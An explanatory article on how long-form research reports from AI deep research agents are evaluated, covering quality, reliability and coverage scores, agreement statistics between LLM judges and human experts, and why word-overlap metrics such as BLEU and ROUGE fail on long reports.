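# Evaluating long-form research reports: quality, reliability and coverage

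## What is being judged and how the scores are checked

A research report is a long, cited text that answers an open question by combining many sources. Market analysts, parliamentary libraries and medical reviewers have long produced them, and AI systems now do too, often within minutes. A deep research agent is an AI system that plans, searches, reads sources and writes a research report with little human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among these products.

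The agent works in a loop, which *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides into five kinds of step: plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise. The agent keeps a record of its plan, evidence and working notes, uses it to choose each step, and adds the result. When it stops, it writes the report from that record. For a question about bike-share schemes, it might find traffic counts for one city, notice that they cover only the summer, and search again for a full year. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model receives a batch of documents and answers from them, has no such loop. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its fixed workflow with the flexible, many-step workflow of a deep research agent.

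Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, draw another distinction, between agents that look for a specific fact (deep search) and agents that have to reconcile and organise what many sources contain (deep research). This matters for marking because a marker can use an answer key to check which city opened the first bike-share scheme, but nobody can write one for "Do bike-share schemes reduce car trips?" One good report might go through the evidence city by city, while another might spend half its length on how researchers estimate the trips that people would otherwise have made by car. The two could have few sentences in common and even lean towards different conclusions, yet an expert might find either useful.

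Long-form reports have no single correct answer, so overlap metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, are a poor fit, and marks out of 100 are hard to assign precisely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why evaluators often ask experts which of two reports they prefer instead of asking for a number.

### Quality, reliability and coverage

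Evaluators can also split the overall question into narrower ones about quality, reliability and coverage. Quality is how well a report is organised, argued and written, and how well it fits the question. Reliability is how far its claims, meaning individual checkable statements, are true, current, supported by its sources and consistent with one another. (Statisticians also use "reliability" for consistency between markers, which is more clearly called "agreement".) Coverage is how much of the information a good report should include is present. To measure it, someone first has to list that information as separate items, called key points.

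*Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these three headings to evaluate business reports but sorts the contents differently. It puts key points under quality and uses "coverage" only for the breadth and depth of the sources, which is better called source coverage. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses quality, redundancy and factuality, and treats comprehensiveness as part of quality. "Quality" or "coverage" scores from two papers can therefore measure different things.

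Suppose someone gives three agents the question about bike-share schemes and car trips. Before reading any of the reports, transport researchers write down 10 key points, including the share of rides that replace a car trip rather than a walk or a bus ride, and the mileage of the vans that move bikes between stations. Markers then give each report a quality score, check its claims against its sources and tick off the key points it covers.

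| Invented example | Quality | Claims supported | Key points present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 90 of 100 | 38 of 40 (95%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Report B | 85 of 100 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Report C | 50 of 100 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Report A reads well and almost everything in it checks out, but it omits six of the ten things a reader needed to know. Report B omits only one, but 15 of its 50 claims are unsupported, and a reader cannot identify them without opening the sources. Although Report C is tedious to read and does not have the highest score in any column, it is the best of the three for someone who needs both reliability and coverage. The lower of those two scores is 80% for C, 70% for B and 40% for A. C would probably suit a policy analyst who plans to rewrite the text anyway. A minister with ten minutes to spare might prefer A, but could not tell from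 reading it what was missing.

### Comparing an automatic score with people

Marking reports by hand is slow, so evaluators use software for much of it, often an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to score or compare reports. The automatic marks are then checked through meta-evaluation, in which people mark some of the same reports and a statistic measures how closely the automatic marks follow theirs.

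Yes-or-no verdicts are the simplest case. Suppose an LLM judge and a human expert each check a report for the same 100 key points, marking each point "met" if the report contains it and "not met" if it does not. These figures are invented too.

| | Human: met | Human: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, here 65 + 20 = 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio) gives an extreme case. If 95% of items belong to one category and two markers label at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

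Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each marker says "met", which is 75% of the time for the judge and 70% for the human. If they kept those rates but ignored the reports, they would both say "met" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would agree 60% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 85% of the time, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, meaning they achieved 62.5% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

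The figure depends on what one takes chance to be. Artstein and Poesio also describe a simpler coefficient, S, which treats every category as equally likely. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 100 verdicts score 0.70. Researchers have often used 0.67 as a pass mark, so this judge would pass on one coefficient and fail on the other. (Artstein and Poesio consider S problematic, with good reason: adding categories that nobody uses pushes it up.)

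Macro-F1 deals with lopsided verdicts in another way, by scoring each verdict separately and then averaging. With the human as the reference, the F1 score for "met" is

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of points that both call "met", FP the number that only the judge calls "met", and FN the number that only the human does. In the table this is 130 / 145, or 0.90. The same sum for "not met" is 40 / 55, or 0.73, and the macro-F1 is the plain average, 0.81. Now imagine a lazy judge that answers "met" every time. It agrees with the human on 70% of verdicts, and its F1 for "met" is a respectable 0.82. But its F1 for "not met" is 0, so its macro-F1 falls to 0.41, and its kappa is exactly 0. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical answers, uses macro-F1 for this reason: the more common verdict cannot dominate the result.

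Scores on a scale call for something else, since a human 78 and an automatic 74 are hardly a disagreement. Here evaluators mostly compare rankings. Suppose people rank five reports 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an automatic score ranks the same reports 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation uses the gap *d* between the two ranks of each report. Without ties, for *n* reports,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

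Four of the gaps are 1 and the fifth is 0, so the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation, tau, is calculated from pairs of reports. Five reports make ten pairs, and the two rankings put eight of them in the same order and two in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Both statistics run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), but they give different numbers for the same data, so a Spearman figure from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall figure from another. Tau is easier to explain. A tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% do not (Miot, 2018, *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*).

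Experts often call two reports equally good, and the tau-b variant adjusts the denominator for such ties. Where experts have compared reports in pairs, evaluators may instead give the share of pairs on which the automatic score matches the experts' choice. Two reports almost never get exactly the same automatic score, so Hwang and colleagues count a small enough difference as a tie. They set the cut-off so that automatic scores produce ties about as often as the experts do.

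Correlation can be high even when software and people give very different scores. If people give three reports 90, 80 and 70 and the software gives them 60, 50 and 40, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the software is always 30 points too harsh. With a pass mark of 65, the software would fail all three reports that people would pass. Miot criticizes researchers for often using correlation as a test of agreement, which it is not. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below people, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports several statistics: rank correlation for the order, mean absolute error for the typical gap in points, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

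These numbers mean little without knowing how well people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of verdicts is nearly as good as a second expert if two experts agree on 87%, but clearly worse if they agree on 99%. The average or majority of several experts is also steadier than any one of them, so a judge may match the group better than the experts match one another. A fairer test puts the judge and a single expert through similar trials. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes close to that. Three senior physicians mark every criterion, and their majority verdict is the reference for the automatic marker. Each physician is scored against a reference made from the other two, with a fourth physician settling cases where those two differ. The automatic marker passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the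 physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval contains their mean. The second condition is generous because a small sample gives a wide interval, which is more likely to contain the mean.

Even excellent agreement does not prove that the marks are right. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, an expert and an LLM judge might both favor Report A because it is well written, and credit it with a key point that it only hints at.

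### Items, reports and systems

Agreement also depends on how much the scores are averaged before they are compared. At item level, the evaluator compares verdicts on single criteria, such as whether Report B contains key point 7. A set of such criteria, often weighted, is called a rubric. At report level, the evaluator compares the scores of individual reports. At system level, the evaluator compares average scores across all of each agent's reports.

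A judge can agree with the human on most items and still rank the reports wrongly. A judge that matches the human on 85% of verdicts will differ on one or two of every ten key points. Reports B and C are one key point apart, so one wrong verdict can tie them and two can reverse their order.

The step from reports to systems is more treacherous. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, set out the two calculations for automatic summaries, and they carry over to reports directly. For question *q*, let $a_q$ be the list of automatic scores, one for each system's report, and $h_q$ the matching list of human scores. Let $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{h}$ be the lists of each system's average score over all *M* questions. Then

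$$r_{\text{system}} = \mathrm{Corr}(\bar{a}, \bar{h})$$

$$r_{\text{report}} = \frac{\mathrm{Corr}(a_1, h_1) + \mathrm{Corr}(a_2, h_2) + \dots + \mathrm{Corr}(a_M, h_M)}{M}$$

where Corr can be Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. The system-level figure averages first and correlates afterwards. The report-level figure correlates the reports on each question and then averages the results. Some researchers pool all the reports regardless of question, which can flatter an automatic score: if the software and the experts both give higher marks on easy questions, the pooled correlation goes up even when the software cannot tell two reports on the same question apart.

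The two levels can come apart completely, as in this invented case with two systems and four questions.

| Question | Human: system X | Human: system Y | Automatic: system X | Automatic: system Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 55 | 55 | 75 |
| 2 | 85 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 55 |
| 4 | 45 | 65 | 90 | 45 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The averages match exactly, and the system-level correlation is 1. But on every question the automatic score is higher for the report that people liked less, so the report-level correlation is −1. Real cases are less extreme, but there too, scores that are too high for one report and too low for the next cancel out in the average. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) points out that a high correlation between systems does not imply one between individual texts. System-level correlation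 may be enough for a company choosing which agent to buy, but a person judging a single report needs report-level correlation.

System-level figures also tend to rest on very few data points. A random ordering of two systems is correct half the time, of three systems one time in six, and of six systems one time in 720. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recompute the correlation many times, each time with a fresh random sample of both the systems and the questions, and use the spread of the results as a confidence interval.

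## Why counting shared words fails on long reports

BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known overlap metrics. Both compare a generated text, the candidate, with a human-written reference and count the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the two share. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, and Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for summaries. By about 2010 each was effectively the standard in its field, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers evaluate generated text. People working on other kinds of generated text kept using human judges, and had evidence that the metrics were unreliable for those texts.

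### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A candidate could cheat by repeating a common word, so BLEU clips the count: an n-gram that occurs once in the reference can match only once. Take the reference "the scheme cut car trips by 12 percent". A candidate made of the word "the" eight times has a precision of 8/8 without clipping and 1/8 with it. If $p_n$ is the clipped precision for runs of *n* words, *c* the length of the candidate and *r* the length of the reference, then

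$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = e^{\min(1 - r/c,\; 0)}$$

BP is the brevity penalty, which counters the opposite trick of writing only a few words that are likely to match. Every word of the candidate "car trips" is in the reference, but with *c* = 2 and *r* = 8 the penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

ROUGE-N is built on recall, so it divides by the length of the reference instead:

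$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It usually combines recall and precision:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{r}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{c}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

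Here are the scores of three candidates against the same reference.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the scheme cut car trips by 21 percent | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| car trips fell by 12 percent under the scheme | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0 |
| driving fell about an eighth after bicycles arrived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only false sentence scores highest. Changing 12 to 21 preserves 7 of the 8 words, 5 of the 7 two-word runs, 4 of the 6 three-word runs and 3 of the 5 four-word runs, so its BLEU score is the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, or 0.71. The second sentence is exactly right but scores zero, because it shares no four-word run with the reference and BLEU multiplies the four fractions together. (BLEU normally avoids such zeros by adding up the matches over a whole collection of sentences before dividing.) The third sentence is roughly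 right, since an eighth is 12.5 percent, but it also scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

The same problem occurs with real answers. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that a sentence claiming wireless routers have "an impact" on people is nearly identical in wording to one claiming "no impact". In another example, the question was how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China. A candidate that included the answer, ten years, had a ROUGE-L of 0.45, while a shorter one that left it out had 0.53.

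They added a bonus for the correct yes-or-no verdict and for correct names, dates and numbers. This raised the correlation between ROUGE-L and human scores from 0.50 to 0.57 on 2,500 answers from five systems. The gain is modest, given that someone first has to label the verdicts and list the correct items.

BLEU worked tolerably in translation because the source sentence determines the content of the translation and, largely, its order, so two good translators will choose many of the same words. Short summaries are less constrained, but summaries of a single news article still draw on few facts and tend to reuse the article's wording. Averaging over many sentences also helps. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports results from a 2018 translation evaluation with between 5 and 16 systems per language. For whole systems translating into English, BLEU had a Pearson correlation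 with human scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for six source languages, and 0.66 for Turkish. For single sentences, its Kendall correlation was only 0.15 to 0.42. Kendall figures are usually lower than Pearson figures on the same data, but not by enough to explain this gap.

### What changes with length

A research report has no source sentence that determines what it should say. Suppose there are ten things worth including about bike-share schemes and a report has room for six. There are 210 ways to choose the six and 720 ways to order them, which makes 151,200 possible outlines, and each outline could be worded in many ways. Many of these outlines would make bad reports, but the reference report follows only one of the good ones.

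Changing the order of sections can halve a report's ROUGE-L score. If a reference has 1,000 words on traffic followed by 1,000 on costs, and a candidate has the same sentences but puts costs first, the longest common subsequence is about half the text, so ROUGE-L is about 0.5. ROUGE-1 ignores order and would be 1. But chance matches inflate ROUGE-1 the most, because any two English texts of 2,000 words share many uses of "the", "of" and "in", and two texts about cycling also share "bike" and "city". A report on bike theft would get all of these matches even if it never mentioned car trips.

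Longer reports tend to share more words with the reference. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) compares two systems that write survey papers, which are long reviews of a research field, and uses surveys by human authors as references. The newer system had higher ROUGE-1 recall (0.448 against 0.419) and ROUGE-2 recall (0.125 against 0.115), but its surveys were also longer. The Spearman correlation between the extra length and the gain in score was 0.67 for ROUGE-1 and 0.39 for ROUGE-2, so length seems to account for part of the gain, though less of it for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. Both systems missed about seven-eighths of the human authors' word pairs, and the score doesn't show whether they missed important findings or phrased them differently.

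### Matching meanings instead of words

An obvious repair is to match words by meaning instead of spelling. BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a token (a word or a piece of one), and tokens with similar meanings in similar contexts get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction:

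$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j} \; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i} \; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ are the embeddings of the reference and candidate tokens, scaled to length 1 so their product is 1 for a perfect match. *r* and *c* are now token counts.

Comparing embeddings instead of exact words helps with paraphrase. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Embeddings allow "imported" to match "foreign". In the translation data, BERTScore's Kendall correlation with human judgments for single sentences was 0.26 to 0.55, higher than BLEU's for all seven source languages.

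BERTScore helps less with small changes that reverse the meaning. The same researchers used pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York, and measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one. The rate was 53% for BLEU and 69% for BERTScore, compared with 50% for guessing. A changed number may be no easier to detect, because two numbers in the same place in otherwise identical sentences, such as "12" and "21", are likely to have similar embeddings.

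BERTScore doesn't do much about length either. It pairs each token with its best match anywhere in the other text, and a longer text offers more chances of a good match by accident. BERT, the language model the metric is named after, can read only 512 tokens at a time, a small part of a typical report. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on translated sentences and image captions. Above all, BERTScore still needs a reference, so if a good report includes a finding that the reference leaves out, that passage has nothing to match.

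BERTScores also bunch together near the top of the scale. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a test of systems that continue stories, they ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 out of 10 across 32 configurations, while the average scores of three LLM judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings were still fairly similar (Spearman correlation 0.70). Zhang and colleagues suggest stretching the scale by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline *b*, then converting each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If random pairs average 0.80, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

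### Tests against human judgement

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) gave an early warning about long answers. They used paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with about 12 human answers per question as references. To find out how high a worthless answer could score, they scored the question repeated five times and, separately, a random answer to a different question. For comparison, they scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. These are the results on the validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

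| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG (an earlier system) | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR (an earlier system) | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Copying the question as the answer scored higher on ROUGE-L than two published systems and came within 1.2 points of human answers. The researchers' own system, which was top of the public leaderboard, scored higher than the human answers, but volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The system was supposed to base its answers on documents it had retrieved, yet replacing those documents with random ones hardly changed its ROUGE-L score (24.2).

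The human score is probably somewhat low because people on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may try to add something different. That does little to justify the metric, since an answer that takes a different angle can still be good.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including law, biology and history, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. ROUGE gave the expert's choice the higher score 58% of the time, and BERTScore did so 57% of the time. Random guessing would match the expert 50% of the time, always picking the longer answer matched 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. The ROUGE and BERTScore figures come from 109 pairs of answers, and random guessing would do at least as well as ROUGE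 on that many pairs about one time in 16.

Length is not a good metric either. In four other sets of comparisons that Xu and colleagues examined, picking the longer answer was right between 48% and 61% of the time. Length is still a useful baseline, because there is little reason to think a metric measures content if it cannot beat length. The experts cared about other things. In a sample of 50 of their explanations, 36 mentioned factual accuracy, and 12 treated completeness as a deciding factor.

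Both of those studies used models that are now obsolete. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is much larger and used newer, though no longer current, models. People rated 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings, separately for each model. The table gives the lowest and highest of the seven correlations for each metric.

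| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LLM judge with detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (ANTIQUE) | −0.14 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Factual, closed (WikiEval) | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

On open-ended questions, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were close to useless. On closed factual questions, ROUGE-L did better than the LLM judge for all seven models, although each figure comes from only 50 answers. So overlap metrics fail when good answers can differ, not whenever a text is longer than a sentence. Research reports are a rather extreme case of such variation.

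The study's third dataset, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions, each with several short correct answers depending on how the question is read. For six of the seven models, checking whether the text contained those answers agreed with people's judgments better than ROUGE-L did. Looking for the few words that matter worked better than counting all of them. Key-point matching extends this approach by looking for the same meaning instead of the exact words.

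Xian and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, whereas Krishna and colleagues found that cutting answers short lowered ROUGE-L. Both results are possible because extra words can raise recall but lower precision if they do not match the reference. The effect of length probably depends on whether the answers are shorter or longer than the references, which makes it hard to compare an agent that writes 2,000 words with one that writes 10,000.

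Overlap metrics have done much better in some recent tests. In *BenGER*, the German law test, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with blind human grades on 45 case solutions and ROUGE had 0.68, while a measure based on sentence embeddings had only 0.32. Longer solutions tend to get higher marks, but controlling for length weakened the link between overlap and grades without removing it. Yet in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), which also evaluates legal answers, BLEU's correlation with human scores for relevance was between 0.05 and 0.25 on two datasets. The tasks differ in several ways, but the marking is a likely reason for the gap. The German graders marked each solution against the same reference that BLEU and ROUGE used, so a solution close to the reference would score well with both the graders and the metrics. Experts who judge a research report usually have no such reference.

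### Where overlap metrics are still useful

Overlap metrics are fast, and they give the same result every time for the same texts and settings. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a standard BLEU program scored 2,998 translated sentences in 5.4 seconds, and BERTScore took 15.6. LLM judges can be less steady. When Xian and colleagues changed only the judge's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, GPT-4o's rank among ten models on WikiEval moved from fourth to sixth at one setting and to second at another. Overlap scores are also hard to dispute because anyone can check whether two texts share a word, although people can still disagree about whether it matters.

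Word-overlap metrics are most useful where writers have little freedom. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) tested BLEU and ROUGE-L on radiology reports. Reports with higher scores tended to have fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and, less strongly, fewer incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). The paper recommends the metrics for quick checks on large numbers of reports, with experts still judging safety and correctness. That seems reasonable for correlations of this size. Even in a narrow field, the choice of formula matters. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), ROUGE-L was one of only two automatic measures that tracked the raters' scores, while BLEU-1, which counts single words, had almost no correlation with them on individual outputs.

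Researchers still use word-overlap metrics elsewhere out of habit. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers and was also the most common automatic metric for dialogue, where a good reply can take almost any form. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but researchers mostly used newer measures alongside BLEU and ROUGE rather than in place of them.

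Evaluations of full-length surveys also count shared words. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) puts ROUGE and BLEU under "surface-level quality", next to scores from LLM judges, and *SurveyGen* (2025) reports ROUGE together with a count of key points. These uses are reasonable because neither paper relies on word matching alone. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (2026) relies on it much more heavily. It measures quality by ROUGE-L against a single expert's report, and it treats high precision as a sign that a text contains little irrelevant or "hallucinated" material. High precision doesn't show this, because the false sentence "The scheme cut car trips by 21 percent" has a precision of 88%, while a true finding that the expert happened to leave out would lower the score. *STRUCTSURVEY* makes a similar unsupported inference when it takes equal precision as evidence that its longer surveys contain no extra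 off-topic content.

A reference report can be useful without counting shared words. Shi and colleagues describe DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, which assesses a report's overall quality against a reference and checks its citations separately.

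## Separating quality, reliability and coverage

QRC-Eval scores business reports for quality, reliability and coverage. Cheng and colleagues built it to compare their own deep research agent, Mind2Report, with eleven others. It is useful to examine because its formulas are explicit and because analysts rated a sample of the reports under the same three headings. The analysts' ratings give some idea of whether the three scores measure three different things.

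Business experts wrote the 200 questions, 33 or 34 in each of six fields, including retail, supply chains and biomedical science. Experts also independently listed the key points for each question. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two markers) of 0.82. Cheng and colleagues saved copies of the cited pages because web pages change and disappear, so anyone who repeats the marking can check claims against the same text. The searches were less uniform because the commercial agents used their own search tools and the others used Google.

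### The seven metrics

The quality score averages two metrics. Relevance is the share of the experts' key points that appear in the report:

$$\text{Relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{key points in the report}}{\text{key points on the experts' list}}$$

To assess structure, an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads only the report's headings and rates how logically they are ordered and grouped. A report with a sensible outline but muddled paragraphs could therefore still score well.

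The reliability score averages three metrics. Two of them start from a list of *N* pairs, each consisting of a claim and the page it cites:

$$\text{Hallucination} = 100 \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i v_i\right), \qquad \text{Temporality} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the page opens, $v_i$ is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the page supports the claim, and $t_i$ is 1 if the page's publication date fits the period in the question. Otherwise each is 0. If a report has 40 such pairs, two links are dead and the judge accepts 36 of the other 38 claims, the hallucination score is 10. "Hallucination" is a harsh name, because a true claim with a dead link counts as one. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, instead leaves out sources that cannot be retrieved. For a question about 2024 and 2025, a traffic count published in 2019 lowers the temporality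 score even if it is the right baseline.

The third reliability metric, consistency, looks for statements in the report that deal with similar things and contradict each other:

$$\text{Consistency} = 100 \left(1 - \frac{\text{similar pairs that contradict each other}}{\text{similar pairs} + \epsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The coverage score averages two metrics, and both concern the sources. Source breadth depends on *D*, the number of different websites, and on $p_i$, the share of sources that come from website *i*:

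$$\text{Breadth} = 5 \, \log(1 + D) \times \left(-\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The part in brackets is the entropy, which is largest when every website supplies the same number of sources. With natural logarithms, 20 websites with equal shares score about 46, but the same 20 score about 16 if one of them supplies 81% of the sources.

Search depth is calculated from web addresses:

$$\text{Depth} = \frac{25}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \left(\text{seg}(u) + 0.2 \, f(u)\right)$$

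*U* is the set of retrieved pages, seg(*u*) is the number of parts in *u*'s address after the site name, and *f*(*u*) is 1 for a file such as a PDF or spreadsheet and 0 for an ordinary page.

These are the results for o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI agent from 2025.

| Heading | Metric | o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Relevance | 63.52 |
| Quality | Structure | 79.18 |
| Reliability | Hallucination (lower is better) | 10.48 |
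| Reliability | Temporality | 79.85 |
| Reliability | Consistency | 64.13 |
| Coverage | Source breadth | 70.80 |
| Coverage | Search depth | 81.75 |

Hallucination has to be turned round before averaging, so that a high number is good:

$$\text{Quality} = \frac{63.52 + 79.18}{2} = 71.4$$

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{(100 - 10.48) + 79.85 + 64.13}{3} = 77.8$$

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{70.80 + 81.75}{2} = 76.3$$

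The three scores are within seven points of each other, but the metrics behind them differ by more. The agent missed more than a third of the key points, while only about a tenth of its claims failed the source check. The consistency figure means that 36% of similar statements contradicted each other, which is hard to believe because it would make the reports close to unreadable. The judge may be marking statements as contradictory when they are not.

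None of the seven metrics measures how well a report argues or how clearly it is written, which most people would count as quality.

### Do the scores measure different things?

To check the metrics, Cheng and colleagues had analysts and other business experts rate 50 reports from 1 to 5 for quality, reliability and coverage. Three experts rated each report, and the researchers averaged their ratings. If quality, reliability and coverage are separate, each metric should correlate strongly with the human ratings of the one it measures and weakly with the ratings of the other two. These are the Spearman correlations.

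| Metric | Human quality | Human reliability | Human coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | **0.784** | 0.342 | 0.457 |
| Structure | **0.621** | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Hallucination | −0.413 | **−0.825** | −0.258 |
| Temporality | 0.317 | **0.648** | 0.224 |
| Consistency | 0.456 | **0.723** | 0.381 |
| Source breadth | 0.552 | 0.326 | **0.764** |
| Search depth | 0.519 | 0.295 | **0.718** |

Every metric passes, so the headings are distinct. In absolute value, the correlations average 0.73 with a metric's own heading (in bold) and 0.37 with the other two. The hallucination score, for example, correlates strongly with the experts' ratings of reliability and hardly at all with their ratings of coverage. But the headings are not independent. None of the correlations is zero, and they all show that a report that does well under one heading tends to do well under the others.

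The separation probably comes partly from giving each metric different material. The judge of structure gets headings, the judge of hallucination gets a claim and a web page, and relevance depends on a list of key points. A judge that reads the whole report and gives several marks at once has more chances to confuse the criteria. LLM judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

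Fifty reports is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.57 for the correlation of 0.342 between relevance and human reliability, and from 0.65 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.784 between relevance and human quality. The intervals do not overlap, so the two correlations probably differ, but the size of the weaker one is very uncertain. The true intervals are wider if several of the 50 reports came from the same agent, since such reports resemble each other.

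A bigger worry is that mixing good and poor agents can inflate the correlations. Suppose 25 reports come from a good agent and 25 from a poor one. The good agent's reports all beat the poor agent's on both quality and reliability, but quality and reliability are uncorrelated within each group. The Spearman correlation over all 50 reports is then 0.75. The agents in QRC-Eval were very unequal, with relevance ranging from 45 to 75. If the sample included both ends of that range, all the correlations in the table are probably too high. This affects strong and weak correlations alike, so it doesn't easily explain why each metric does best under its own heading.

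The validation provides little evidence about comparisons between closely matched models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four sets of test questions, with answers marked by LLM judges. When the comparison was limited to ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four sets.

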